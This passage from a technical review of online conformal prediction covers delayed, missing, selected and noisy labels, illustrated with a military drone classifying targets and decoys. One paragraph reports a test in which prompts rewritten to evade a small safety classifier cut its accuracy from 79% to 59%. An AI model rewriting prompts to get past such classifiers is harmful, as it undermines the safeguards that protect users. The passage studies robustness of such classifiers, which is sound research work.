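The simulations used artificial forecast errors and delays of 1 to 40 steps, and most runs lasted 7,000 steps. Methods were compared by interval score, where lower is better. The score is the width of the interval plus a penalty when the true value falls outside it. At α = 0.1, the penalty is 20 times the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the interval.

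- With independent errors, the delay made no difference. Larger steps only worsened the score, from about 4.15 to 4.43.
- When each error repeated part of the previous one, the ratio explained the results much better than the delay alone. Results for processes with different memories differed 79% less when the runs were grouped by ratio. Below a ratio of about 1, the method could exploit the pattern in the errors and scored better than with independent ones. Above 1, this advantage disappeared.
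- When only the size of the errors was predictable, as in the volatility model for stocks, grouping by ratio reduced the differences by 46%, and there was no clear threshold at 1.
- When the process switched at random between two regimes, the ratio explained little of the overall score. It did explain when rescaling the intervals to the current regime helped.
- After sudden shifts, longer delays made the temporary loss of coverage deeper, but not consistently longer.

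According to the bound, steps should be larger for longer delays, but in the simulations with correlated errors the best step dropped sharply as the ratio approached 1. The results differ in what they measure, since the bound concerns coverage at one moment and the score improves mostly when intervals are narrower. The best step was also chosen separately for each setting after the results were known, so a team in the field should expect to do worse.

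Rescaling could also mislead a drone team if the drone widens its distance estimates in fog and narrows them in clear air. In the volatility simulations, this kind of adjustment improved the score when the delay was shorter than the memory. It worsened the score when the delay was longer, because conditions had changed between the forecast and the outcome. The paper gave the method perfect information about current conditions, so better weather sensors wouldn't have solved the problem, though a good weather forecast might have.

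### A limited number of open cases

A damage-assessment team can keep only so many cases open at once. Wang and Simeone therefore add a capacity K, the largest number of pending outcomes the system can track.

Their method randomizes whether the team follows a look and for how long. When an outcome arrives, the method divides the usual step by the probability that the team would still have been following that look. If the team follows one look in 50 until its outcome arrives, each outcome counts 50 times, to represent the 49 looks the team didn't follow as well as the one it did. The team doesn't need to follow full or empty lists, because their results are known in advance.

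If only the maximum delay is known, the bound is lowest when the team chooses each look for follow-up with the same small probability and never drops a chosen look before the maximum delay has passed. The table gives the bound for 10,000 looks, a maximum delay of 50 looks and a step of 0.005.

| Open cases allowed | Share of looks followed | Margin around the 10% miss rate | Rise in threshold after one reported miss |
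|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.34 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.7% | 0.064 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 5.3% | 0.043 | 0.085 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.025 | 0.0045 |

Five open cases are nearly enough for a useful long-run average, even though 50 outcomes are pending at any time. Wang and Simeone show that the necessary capacity grows only with the logarithm of T divided by the maximum delay. But the last column shows a serious drawback. With five open cases, a single reported miss moves the threshold by a quarter of the 0-to-1 score range, and with one open case, a miss fills the list for a long time. A smaller step avoids this but widens the margin. The margins limit only the expected miss rate, averaged over the random choices of which cases to follow.

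If delays vary at random and the team knows their distribution, the mean delay replaces the maximum in the bound. The method then drops a case once its outcome is unlikely to arrive soon, to make room for a new one. Wang and Simeone tested the method with simulated delays on tumour images, question answering, photographs and the choice of radio beams. They report error rates close to the target and faster convergence with more capacity.

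### Labels that arrive by chance

Some looks never get a label at all. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, propose intermittent quantile tracking for this case. The threshold stays put when no label arrives. When one does, it moves by

(γ/p) × (err − α),

where p is the probability that this look would get a label. If one look in ten gets a label, each label counts ten times, so the average movement is the same as if every label had arrived. Zhao and colleagues give a version for ACI's level as well.

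With scores between 0 and 1 and a constant step, the expected miss rate stays within 1/(γT) + 1/(pT) of the target. For γ = 0.005 and p = 0.1, this is 210/T, or 2.1 percentage points after 10,000 looks. Unlike ACI's guarantee, this one holds on average over which labels arrive, not for certain in each sequence. With 1,000 labels among 10,000 looks, chance alone typically makes the miss rate on labelled looks differ from the overall rate by about 1 percentage point.

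Zhao and colleagues tested the method on stock prices and electricity data, giving it as few as 10% of the true values. On Amazon's share price, dividing by p brought coverage closer to 90% when the basic step was small. When the step was large, it mainly made the intervals much wider, for the same reason as in the table above.

Dividing by p matters most when some kinds of look are labelled more often than others. Suppose half of the looks are over open ground, where 50% get a label, and half are over forest, where 5% do. If the lists miss 8% of objects on open ground and 30% in forest, the true miss rate is 19%, but the rate among labelled looks is only 10% because most labels come from open ground. Ordinary ACI with a 10% target would therefore not lengthen the lists. Dividing by p gives each forest label ten times the weight of one from open ground, which brings the estimated miss rate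 to 19%, so the method lengthens the lists.

A team may also have prior knowledge of the scores, for instance from last winter. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) uses this knowledge to decide how far to move the threshold. The method takes small steps where the prior puts many scores, because a small change in the threshold there affects many lists, and larger steps where the prior puts few. ACI does something similar when it moves a level and takes the threshold from the old calibration scores.

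This method also divides by p, and its limit on the expected miss rate depends on the smallest p in the sequence. One short stretch in which 1% of looks get a label loosens the limit for the entire campaign. Long-run coverage holds even if the prior is wrong, but a very narrow prior also loosens the limit.

Wang and colleagues tested it by locating devices in three buildings from wireless signal strength. The model had 1,000 training examples from the first building, 2,000 from the second and 8,000 from the third, and the probability of receiving a label was 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Over 2,400 predictions, the miss rate converged to the 10% target. A Bayesian method with the same prior but no coverage guarantee finished with a miss rate above 10%. The prior also reduced the total quantile penalty compared with intermittent ACI.

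### When nobody knows the label rate

If every look has the same chance p of getting a label, the team doesn't need to know p, because a wrong value only changes the size of the steps. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* proves long-run coverage on all looks for a constant, unknown label rate, provided the method's widest sets seldom miss. A drone that can list every possible label meets that condition automatically.

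Errors in p do matter when the labelling rate varies. Suppose the team believes that 10% of forest looks get a label, but the true figure is 5%. Forest labels then get half the weight they should. The method could settle at a miss rate of 4% on open ground and 22% in forest. It would calculate the average miss rate as 10%, when the true average is 13%.

Without an assumption about why labels arrive, we can infer almost nothing about the unlabelled looks from the labelled ones. The panel-data paper derives the range of possible miss rates. If 10% of looks get a label and the lists miss 10% of those, the overall miss rate can be anything from 1%, if every unlabelled look is a hit, to 91%, if every one is a miss. No method can narrow this range from the labels it receives, because misses on unlabelled looks are never observed. The chance of a label may even depend on whether the list was right,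 and dividing by a p estimated from the images can't correct for that.

When labels go missing at random, the fairly small share that remains can help a lot. The panel-data paper hid 80% of the target outcomes at random in three datasets: hourly returns of American stocks, sales of individual products, and household electricity use. The table gives average coverage for a 90% target and, in brackets, coverage for the worst-covered tenth of stocks, products or households.

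| Data | Split conformal | Own level only | W-TQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock returns | 0.904 (0.636) | 0.922 (0.813) | 0.926 (0.848) |
| Product sales | 0.904 (0.579) | 0.931 (0.827) | 0.925 (0.847) |
| Electricity use | 0.902 (0.646) | 0.924 (0.836) | 0.935 (0.858) |

The lowest coverage rose by roughly 20 points with only 100 to 120 outcomes per unit, but all three methods also received fresh outcomes from hundreds of other units at every step. A drone that receives 20% of its own labels and none from other units would probably improve more slowly.

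### Asking for a label instead of giving a list

In the methods so far, outside circumstances determined which labels were late or missing. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) lets the system request labels. On each look, the system either gives a list or requests the true label, but never both, so it can never check whether a list it gave was right. This resembles a drone that either classifies an object itself or sends the image to an analyst.

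The list contains every label whose softmax value lies within m of the largest one. With m = 0.3, the object with values of 0.52 for tank and 0.31 for infantry fighting vehicle gets both labels. With m = 1, every object gets all six. The system chooses m from a fixed menu, here the 11 values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. At each look it does the following:

1. With a small probability ε, request the label and give no list.
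2. When the answer arrives, work out the reward that each value of m would have earned. A list without the true label earns 0, and one with it earns 1 − m(1 − β), where β is a setting between 0 and 1. Tighter thresholds earn more.
3. Give this answer a weight of 1/ε, so that the running totals are correct on average even though most looks have no answer.
4. On all other looks, pick m at random, strongly favouring the values with the highest totals, and give the list.

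The system guarantees coverage of at least β minus its regret per look. Setting m = 1 gives the full list, which always contains the true label and earns exactly β, so using it for all T looks would earn βT. The best single m earns at least that much, and the system earns the best m's total minus its regret, so it earns at least βT minus the regret. A look earns at most 1, and earns nothing unless its list is correct, so the number of correct lists is also at least βT minus the regret. Dividing by T gives the coverage guarantee.

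Skalse and colleagues prove that with a request rate of 1/T^(1/3), the expected regret per look is at most (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3), where M is the number of thresholds on the menu. For M = 11 the numerator is 4.1, which gives the following values for β = 0.9:

| Looks | Share of looks spent on requests | Guaranteed expected coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | 0.71 |
| 100,000 | 2.2% | 0.81 |
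| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.86 |

Requests count as misses here. On average, therefore, about 100 of every 1,000 looks go to the analyst, at least 490 get a correct list, and the remaining 410 have no guarantee. In a single run of a million looks, the coverage reached with 95% probability is only 0.78.

Raising β to 1 would raise the guarantee above 90% after about 69,000 looks, but every correct list would then earn the same reward, so the reward would no longer favour short lists. Even with β = 0.9, the system tends to choose long lists. A threshold of m = 0.5 earns 0.95 when the list is correct, so it earns more than the full list only if its lists are correct on at least 95% of looks. Actual coverage can therefore be well above β.

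An adaptive version corrects for this. It estimates its past coverage from the requested labels and adjusts β at the start of each period. Each period is twice as long as the one before. If the target is 0.9 and the estimate is 0.95, the next period uses β = 0.85.

Skalse and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and on small photographs with 10 or 100 classes, and tested them on digits from another source and on corrupted versions of the same kinds of image. Over ten runs at each setting, coverage was always above both the network's accuracy without a prediction set and the theoretical limit. The adaptive version's coverage was closer to its target and its sets were smaller, especially on the harder data.

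Another test, closer to deception by an enemy, used a small language model to sort prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. Prompts rewritten to evade the model cut its accuracy from 79% to 59%. Skalse and colleagues compared their method, which requested about 5% of the labels, with ACI, which received all of them. ACI needed slightly shorter lists for the same coverage. The number of thresholds to choose from mattered more. Increasing it from 8 to 64 shortened the average list on the rewritten prompts from 5.75 labels to 2.99, but coverage fell from 78% to 72%.

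For a weapon system, the hardest condition to meet is that the sequence of objects must be fixed in advance. This can hold even if the enemy knows the classifier and the algorithm, but not if the enemy reacts to what the drone does. In practice enemies do react, and convoys scatter after the first strike.

The same random requests would work with intermittent quantile tracking. When the drone requests a label, it can work out the list it would have given and check whether the analyst's answer is on it. With a step of 0.005 and requests again counted as misses, the averaging argument for missing labels gives expected coverage of at least 0.62 after 1,000 looks and 0.89 after a million. This holds even if the enemy reacts to earlier looks, as long as it can't predict which look the drone will refer next. Skalse and colleagues' method adds the limit on regret for a reward that favours tight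 thresholds.

### Random requests and the human analyst

Armies already refer doubtful images to people, so the practical question is whether these methods improve on that. Referral shortens the wait for labels. If a drone takes one look per second and an analyst answers within two minutes, the label arrives at most 120 looks late. A damage assessment that takes a day arrives 86,400 looks late. With that delay, the shared threshold's margin takes about ten days of continuous looks to fall to 10 percentage points, even if every look is assessed.

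However, the label requests have to be random, and operators usually send the analyst only the images on which the network has low confidence. They wouldn't send a truck with a well-made plywood turret, because the network labels it a tank with high confidence. If such decoys make up 5% of looks, referral by difficulty never reveals those misses. Random requests on 1% of looks would include about five decoys in every 10,000 looks.

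The two kinds of referral can work together. Zhao and colleagues built a robot arm that requests help from a human expert whenever its prediction interval is wide, and the expert may also step in at random. When the expert switched from wiping a surface in a straight line to wiping in a zigzag, the intervals widened, the robot requested help more often, and it learned the new movement faster than with earlier methods. But the cut-off for requesting help needs to be chosen carefully, because at a low setting in simulation, the robot requested help 70% to 80% of the time before anything had changed.

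A drone could similarly refer every look that the network is unsure about, plus a random 2% of the rest. Labels from the uncertain looks would have a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 50, and the margin on the expected miss rate would be 250/T. Without the random 2%, the request probability p would be zero whenever the network was confident, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Skalse and colleagues proved that making requests depend on the image can't improve the worst case over a fixed request rate, though it may help when the data have a pattern.

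Unlike referral by difficulty, random requests make analysts label many obvious images. At the earlier rough estimate of 60 million looks a month, Skalse and colleagues' formula gives a request rate of 0.26%, or about 153,000 images. At one minute each, that would keep about 16 analysts busy full-time. Their rule also withholds the drone's list on those looks, even urgent ones. An army could avoid this by showing the operator the list and sending the image to the analyst at the same time, which turns the problem back into one of labels missing at random.

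All of these methods treat the analyst's answer as the true label. If the analyst also mistakes the plywood turret for a tank, the list {tank} counts as correct, and the drone then shortens its lists.

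## What happens when labels are selected or wrong?

Suppose a drone's lists miss 10% of objects, and labels arrive for 60% of the objects they get right but only 10% of those they miss. This could easily happen if most labels come from strikes. A tank that the drone lists as a tank often ends up on strike video, but one it lists as a truck may drive away unchecked.

Out of 1,000 looks, 900 are hits and 100 are misses. The log contains only the looks that get a label, which are 540 of the hits and 10 of the misses, so its apparent miss rate is 10 out of 550, or 1.8%.

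If the team runs ACI on the labelled looks alone, the lists get shorter until 10% of the labelled looks are misses. If the true miss rate is then m, labelled misses make up 0.1m of all looks and labelled hits make up 0.6(1 − m). Solving

0.1m / (0.1m + 0.6(1 − m)) = 0.1

gives m = 0.4. Out of 1,000 looks there are now 400 misses, 40 of them labelled, and 600 hits, 360 of them labelled. The log shows 40 misses in 400 looks, exactly on target, while the true miss rate is 40%. ACI's theorem still holds, but only for the labelled looks.

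Coverage declines gradually. If conditions are stable and the miss rate matches the working level (20% at a level of 0.2, for example), the level rises by an average of 0.15γ(0.4 − m) per look, where m is the miss rate. With γ = 0.005, the gap between the miss rate and 40% halves about every 920 looks, so a miss rate that starts at 10% reaches 25% after the first 920.

Both figures assume that the label rates stay at 60% and 10% regardless of the object, the weather or the length of the list. Shorter lists might lead to more strikes and therefore more labels, so 40% illustrates how large the error can be and isn't a forecast. The only visible symptom is a drop in the share of looks with a label from 55% to 40%, which a week of bad weather could also cause.

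### What random audits restore

Methods for labels that go missing at random divide each update by the chance of getting a label. If the team estimates this chance from the images, it may get 55% for every look, and dividing every update by the same number leaves the apparent miss rate at 1.8%. The right weights are 1/0.6 for hits and 1/0.1 for misses, which turn the 540 labeled hits and 10 labeled misses into the true totals of 900 and 100. But finding these weights requires knowing how many misses never got a label.

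The log can't settle this. It would look the same if every hit got a label and the true miss rate were 46%.

A random audit breaks the link between whether a list was right and whether the object gets a label. The team picks looks at random, before anyone knows the outcome, and then finds out what each object was, even when that is inconvenient. On average, 10% of the audited lists are misses. The team can also count how many of those misses would have got a label anyway, and use the result to reweight the much larger ordinary log for as long as the label rates stay the same.

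An audit has to identify the object in nearly every look it selects. If investigators identify the object in 90% of audited hits but only 60% of audited misses, the audit shows a miss rate of 6.9% when the true rate is 10%.

### When only a correct list reveals the label

Selection is milder when someone either picks the right answer from the list or reports that it isn't there. The true label then stays unknown only when the list leaves it out. Researchers call this semi-bandit feedback. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) gives the example of a search tool whose user either selects the right document or reports a failed search.

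ACI can run on this feedback, because it needs only hits and misses. But if the team also adds new scores to the calibration set, the set becomes biased toward low scores, because the team sees only scores below the threshold. Suppose the threshold covers 90% of looks and the team recalibrates on only those looks. The new 90% quantile covers 81% of all looks, and another round lowers this to 73%.

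Ge and colleagues avoid this spiral with a method called semi-bandit prediction sets (SPS). For the drone it would work like this:

1. Start with a threshold so high that every list is full.
2. After a hit, record the true label's score. After a miss, record the current threshold in its place.
3. For each possible threshold, compute the share of recorded scores that it would miss and add a safety margin of √(log T / t) after t of T looks.
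4. Move to the lowest threshold for which this sum is at most 10%, but never raise the threshold again.

The substitution in step 2 is harmless because the threshold only moves down. A missed score is above the current threshold, so it is also above every later one, whatever its exact value.

With probability at least 1 − 2/T, the threshold never drops below the ideal one. Every look then has at least a 90% chance of a hit, which is a much stronger guarantee than a long-run average. But the safety margin makes the start slow. For T = 10,000, the margin stays above 0.1 for the first 921 looks, so the drone lists all six labels until then. At the end the margin is still 0.03, so the method aims for 93% coverage.

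Ge and colleagues tested SPS over 10,000 rounds on ImageNet photographs, document retrieval and simulated auctions. It reached 90% coverage in all three tasks and never used a threshold that was too strict. ACI, which added new scores only after hits, fell short of 90% in all three. This is a little surprising, because ACI's guarantee holds even with badly chosen calibration scores. Perhaps the test version used the worst recorded score instead of a full list when the level fell below zero, or its step size was too small to reach the target in 10,000 rounds. Online updates with shrinking step sizes, which need no stored scores, also reached the target, but more slowly.

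The SPS guarantee requires independent looks drawn from one unchanging distribution. If the threshold has settled at 0.85 by the end of summer, it stays there when it snows, and coverage drops permanently to 77%.

### Semi-bandit feedback from an opponent

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* drops the assumption of independence. Its algorithm, OCP-Unlock+, keeps a running total for each threshold in a fixed set and picks one at random, favouring those with high totals. A hit reveals the true label, so the algorithm can calculate how every threshold would have done. After a miss, every stricter threshold would have missed too, but there is no way to determine which looser ones would have succeeded. The algorithm scores the looser ones as misses as well, but with a larger bonus that makes it more likely to pick them later.

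With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.19 when the list contains the true label and 0.91 when it doesn't, with a small adjustment for the length of the list. The algorithm has low regret against an opponent who reacts to earlier lists, and the paper derives a coverage guarantee from this.

That derivation's bound on the excess miss rate includes an extra term that the paper checks only in experiments. When we expand this term from its definition, it contains the excess miss rate itself, so we can conclude almost nothing about coverage from the inequality.

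Low regret does limit misses in a more direct way. A full list always has a loss of 0.19, and each miss has a loss 0.72 higher than that. Apart from the adjustment for length, the miss rate therefore can't exceed the regret per look divided by 0.72. With 50,000 looks, one term of the regret bound alone allows a miss rate of about 14% with 20 thresholds and about 60% with 200. By this argument, as the regret per look shrinks, the miss rate must fall towards zero instead of 10%, which means long lists.

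In the experiments, OCP-Unlock+ did better than these bounds. One test used 50,000 ImageNet photographs, a target miss rate of 15% and a scoring function that changed over time. OCP-Unlock+'s miss rate approached the target, while SPS's kept drifting down. On airfoil data whose inputs changed after a third of the sequence, OCP-Unlock+ kept its miss rate below the 10% target, but its intervals were wider than those of MVP, the multivalid method, which received every true label. SPS became less reliable on this data.

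### How a strike differs from a search tool

Post-strike inspection superficially resembles semi-bandit feedback. If the list was {tank, infantry fighting vehicle}, investigators find either one of those vehicles or something else. In one respect, inspection is more informative than semi-bandit feedback, because investigators who find the wreckage of a truck with a plywood turret learn the true label even though the list omitted it.

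The search tool's user always reports a failure, whereas a missing inspection report could follow a hit or a miss. If the team ignores looks without a report, it returns to the 40% miss rate. If it counts them all as misses, even a list of all six labels appears to miss 40% of the time because only 60% of hits get a report, so the drone lists all six on every look.

Longer lists would also produce fewer labels in the field, because a list that includes "ambulance" should stop the strike, and then nobody inspects the object. The semi-bandit model assumes the opposite, that a longer list reveals more labels and a full list always reveals the true one. SPS depends on labels from long lists in its first 921 looks, but in the field those looks would produce the fewest labels.

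### Random annotation errors

Some labels arrive but are wrong. Random errors usually make the lists longer. Suppose 5% of the calibration labels are wrong and the network gives them all terrible scores. Half of the 10% of scores above the threshold then come from wrong labels, so the threshold leaves out only about 5% of the correct labels and coverage rises to nearly 95%. If 10% or more of the labels are wrong in this way, the lists include almost every possible label.

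*Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise* (Einbinder, Bates and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of wrong labels on small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. The study treated the majority vote as the truth and calibrated on one person's labels, about 5% of which differed from the majority. Coverage rose from 90% to about 93%, and the lists got longer.

Label errors can raise or lower coverage, depending on the scores of the wrong labels. In a simulation with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues changed 5% of the labels. Random changes raised coverage to around 94%, while changing the rarest classes to the most frequent one lowered it. An annotator who writes "truck" for every ambulance would make the second kind of error. If the network has also learned to classify ambulances as trucks, these images get good scores, and the threshold falls. They also prove that for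 any kind of label error, some scoring function makes coverage worse. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) also finds that errors can raise or lower coverage, depending on how the scores are distributed.

A team that knows how often labels are wrong can allow for the errors without knowing their pattern. If at most 5% of labels are wrong, the team can calibrate for 95% coverage. In at least 95% of cases, the list will then contain the label an annotator would have written. That label is wrong in at most 5% of cases, so the list will contain the true label in at least 90%.

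For ACI, Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, give a formula. Suppose that with probability ε, a class drawn at random from all K classes replaces the true label. Long-run coverage then exceeds 90% by

ε / (1 − ε) × (0.9 − average list length / K).

With six classes, an average of two labels per list and ε = 0.1, this is 6 percentage points. The sign changes only when the average list is longer than 0.9K (5.4 labels for the drone), and lists that long are useless.

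Xi and colleagues also correct for the error when ε is known. They subtract the number of misses that random labels alone would produce, a number that depends on how many classes the list leaves out. In the example, a reported miss counts as 1.04 misses and a reported hit as −0.07, which averages out to the true miss rate. On ImageNet with ε = 0.15, ordinary updates left coverage 8.4 points from its target, and lists averaged 171 labels. The correction reduced the gap to 0.2 points and the average list to 13 labels.

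### Wrong reports of hits and misses

Errors can also affect the hit-or-miss report itself, for example when a radio link garbles it. Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, allow any pattern of such errors. Let F be the number of hits that someone reports as misses and H the number of misses that someone reports as hits. For scores between 0 and 1 and a step size of η, the miss rate over T looks stays within

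(1 + η) / (ηT) + |F − H| / T + max(0.1H, 0.9F) / T

of 10%. The first term is the usual one. The second is zero if the two kinds of error are equally common. The third arises because false misses can keep raising the threshold after the list is already full, and false hits can keep lowering it after the list is empty.

Hits are nine times as common as misses, so most random errors turn hits into misses, and the errors don't cancel out. The table shows the true miss rate when 10% of reports are misses, first for errors that are equally likely to affect a hit or a miss, and then for errors that only turn misses into hits.

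| Chance that an affected report is wrong | Errors in both directions | Only misses reported as hits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 10.1% |
| 5% | 5.6% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 0%, full lists | 11.1% |
| 50% | 0%, full lists | 20% |
| 75% | 0%, full lists | 40% |

Wang and colleagues propose two remedies. The first, filtering, ignores any report that must be false, such as a miss on a full list, which removes the third term of the bound. The second also estimates how often reports are wrong. To do this, the system gives some full lists and some empty ones, whose correct results are known beforehand, and counts the false reports. It then adjusts every later report for this error rate. At a rate of 5%, a reported miss counts as 1.06 misses and a reported hit as −0.06.

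In a test on 10,000 photographs from 100 classes, ordinary updates with random errors produced lists that included nearly every class. Filtering helped somewhat, and compensation kept coverage close to 90% after only 50 looks were used to measure the error rate. When errors came in long runs, as from a faulty sensor, occasional test lists worked well if the gaps between them were short compared with the runs.

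This approach is better suited to errors caused by a bad radio link than to an analyst's mistakes. An analyst who mistakes a plywood turret for a tank will still correctly report that a list of every possible label contains the truth and that an empty list doesn't, so the test lists would show an error rate of zero despite the analyst's mistake.

### Analysts who confirm, and decoys

An analyst who sees the drone's list before judging the image may agree with it even when it is wrong. The label errors then all record wrong lists as correct, as in the last column of the table. Unlike random errors, these shorten the lists. If the analyst accepts half of the wrong lists, ACI settles at a true miss rate of 20%, while the logged miss rate stays at 10%.

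Selection makes this worse. Suppose the true miss rate is 60%, labels arrive for 60% of hits and 10% of misses, and the analyst accepts half of the labeled misses as correct. Out of 1,000 looks, 240 of the 400 hits and 60 of the 600 misses get a label. The analyst records only 30 of those 60 as misses, so the miss rate in the log is 30 out of 300, or 10%.

Asking analysts to write down a class before they see the list should reduce this bias. It doesn't help when the image itself misleads them, as decoys are meant to. If trucks with plywood turrets make up 5% of looks, and both the network and the analyst always take them for tanks, none of these misses appears in the log. ACI adjusts the lists until the recorded misses reach 10% of looks, so the true miss rate is 15%. If the enemy raises the decoy share to 30%, the true miss rate rises to 40%.

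Standard corrections for wrong labels also fail on decoys. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025), for instance, assumes that among objects of the same true class, the annotation error doesn't depend on the image. But a truck with a turret gets labeled "tank", while an ordinary truck gets labeled correctly. Asking more annotators doesn't help either if they all look at the same picture. In the study by Einbinder and colleagues, an error shared by most of the 50 annotators would have counted as the true label.

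The enemy can also cause the opposite error by scattering splintered wood around a burnt-out tank. If assessors then record a correct list as a miss on more than 10% of looks, the drone eventually lists all six labels. A random audit can expose both tricks, but only if it uses evidence the enemy hasn't staged, such as a ground inspection of the vehicle.

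## What can be done without labels, and how is lost coverage noticed?

A drone collects plenty of images even when labels are late, selected or wrong, so several methods try to repair coverage from the images alone. None of them can detect concept shift that leaves the images unchanged, as decoys can. Suppose two worlds produce identical images, but every tank-shaped object is a tank in one and half are trucks with plywood turrets in the other. A method that uses only the new images and the old archive gives the same lists in both worlds, however many images it gets.

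Suppose a method guaranteed 90% coverage without labels, whatever the relation between images and labels. Every object might be a tank, so "tank" would have to be on at least 90% of the lists. Every object might instead be an ambulance, so "ambulance" would too, and the same goes for the other four labels. The lists would then average at least 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 labels, as many as those of the drone with the lens cap on.

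A more useful guarantee needs an assumption about the change, such as the label shift assumed in Podkopaev and Ramdas's *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021). *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* starts from the fact that the true label's score lies between the smallest and largest of the six scores, which holds without any such assumption. With a fixed threshold, coverage therefore lies between the share of lists that are full and the share that aren't empty. If no January list is full and 1% are empty, coverage is between 0% and 99%.

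### Longer lists when the network is unsure

Label-free repairs rely on a network becoming less certain as its images become stranger. Kasa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels*, measure this with entropy, which is 0 when a network puts all its probability on one label and largest when it gives every label the same probability. Their method, entropy-scaled conformal prediction (ECP), has three steps:

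1. Compute the entropy of the softmax values, −Σ p log p, for each new image.
2. Find the 90% quantile of these entropies, u.
3. If u is above 1, multiply every softmax value by u, or by u² in a stronger version, and compare the result with the old cut-off.

With u = 1.4, the drone's cut-off of 0.15 works like a cut-off of 0.107, or 0.077 in the stronger version. A further variant also changes the network slightly after each batch of new images to lower the entropy of its predictions, giving more weight to images on which the network is already fairly confident.

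*WQLCP* (Alijani and Najjaran, 2025) uses a second network that compresses each image into a short code and rebuilds it. The reconstruction loss, which is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, tends to be high for unfamiliar images. The method multiplies the softmax values by the 90% quantile of this loss and also uses the loss to weight the calibration images.

The table gives coverage for a 90% target, with the average number of labels per list in brackets. The ECP columns use the stronger scaling, and all the WQLCP results come from its ResNet version.

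| Images | Fixed threshold | ECP | ECP with adaptation | WQLCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.81 (2.5) | 0.91 (7.6) | 0.91 (8.7) | 0.93 (8.9) |
| Drawings and other renditions | 0.50 (3.4) | 0.72 (23.3) | 0.80 (16.1) | 0.78 (11.1) |
| Photographs chosen because networks misclassify them | 0.03 (3.4) | 0.27 (15.1) | 0.30 (10.1) | 0.65 (12.1) |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.84 (3.9) | 0.88 (5.5) | 0.89 (5.6) | – |
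| Satellite images | 0.87 (6.2) | 0.96 (15.3) | 0.94 (16.4) | – |

The repairs work well for mild shifts and poorly for severe ones. On the satellite images, ECP more than doubled the length of the lists to close a three-point gap in coverage, and overshot the target. Kasa and colleagues acknowledge that their methods lose the statistical guarantee.

Alijani and Najjaran claim to keep it but give no proof, and even with a stronger network WQLCP covered only 74% of the misclassified photographs. Each calibration image's weight is its reconstruction loss divided by that of the new image. For a given new image, the divisor is the same for every calibration image, so it cancels and the weights don't depend on the new image. Scaling also doesn't change the order in which a network ranks the labels, so WQLCP's lead over ECP at similar list lengths may come from a different network.

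An outside test found a larger weakness in ECP. On the most severe image corruptions, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* measured 30% coverage with the old threshold and 86% with ECP, whose lists averaged 282 of the 1,000 labels. When the class frequencies changed as well, ECP's coverage was only 31% and its lists averaged about four labels, so the scaling had hardly any effect.

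The paper's own method learns weights for the calibration scores from 300 unlabelled images. It reached about 84% coverage in both cases, with lists of roughly 266 labels. On mild corruptions, it reached 95% coverage with lists of 29 labels, when 11 labels would have been enough for 90%. The paper therefore advises users to check for a shift before using the method.

With only six labels, entropy scaling can't lower the cut-off as far as it can with the many classes in these tests. The entropy of six softmax values can't exceed log 6 = 1.79 (natural logarithm), so the drone's cut-off of 0.15 can fall only to 0.084, or to 0.047 with the stronger scaling. In the running example, the January snow requires a cut-off of 0.05. ECP would reach it only if at least a tenth of the looks had almost equal softmax values for all six labels. And if the network is fully confident that a plywood turret is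 a tank, the entropy doesn't rise at all.

### List length as an alarm

The same signal can be used to warn of lost coverage instead of repairing it. Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024), in *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, propose that a satellite or aircraft compare its average list length with the average during calibration. This takes almost no computing power and needs no labels. They tested it at the German Aerospace Center on satellite images with ten land-use classes, adding the kinds of noise that sensors produce.

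With ResNet-50 and a 90% target, the average list grew from 1.1 labels on clean images to 3.2 under the mildest random noise and 6.4 under the strongest. With the networks InceptionV3 and DenseNet161, it stayed close to one label at every noise level because these networks remained confident, so the alarm would never have gone off. Bhattacharjee and Jung conclude that a less confident network is better for this kind of monitoring. Before relying on list length, a team should at least add noise to its own images and check whether the lists grow.

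### A bet against exchangeability

Vovk and colleagues developed a monitor, the conformal test martingale, that has a proven limit on false alarms. When the true label of a look arrives, the team computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of archived scores worse than the new one. A tank that fits its label worse than 95% of the archive has a p-value of 0.05. If old and new looks are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1.

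A gambler starts with 1 euro and bets on small p-values. Each look multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, where p is the p-value of that look. A p-value of 0.05 turns 1 euro into 1.45 euros, and a p-value of 0.95 turns it into 0.55. When the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1 and the game is fair, so a large fortune is evidence that the looks have changed.

A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 euro and never borrows has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching c euros. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at c euros would have more than 1 euro on average, which a fair game doesn't allow. An alarm set at 100 euros therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the drone flies.

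In the January snow, 23% of looks have a p-value below 0.1. If the p-values are spread evenly below 0.1 and evenly above it, this gambler's fortune grows by about 1.5% per look and reaches 100 euros after roughly 310 labelled looks. Practical versions divide the money among several bets and shift it towards those that are winning.

Each look has to be at a different object. If thirteen consecutive video frames show the same oddly camouflaged tank, each with a p-value of 0.05, the fortune passes 100 euros because of a single vehicle.

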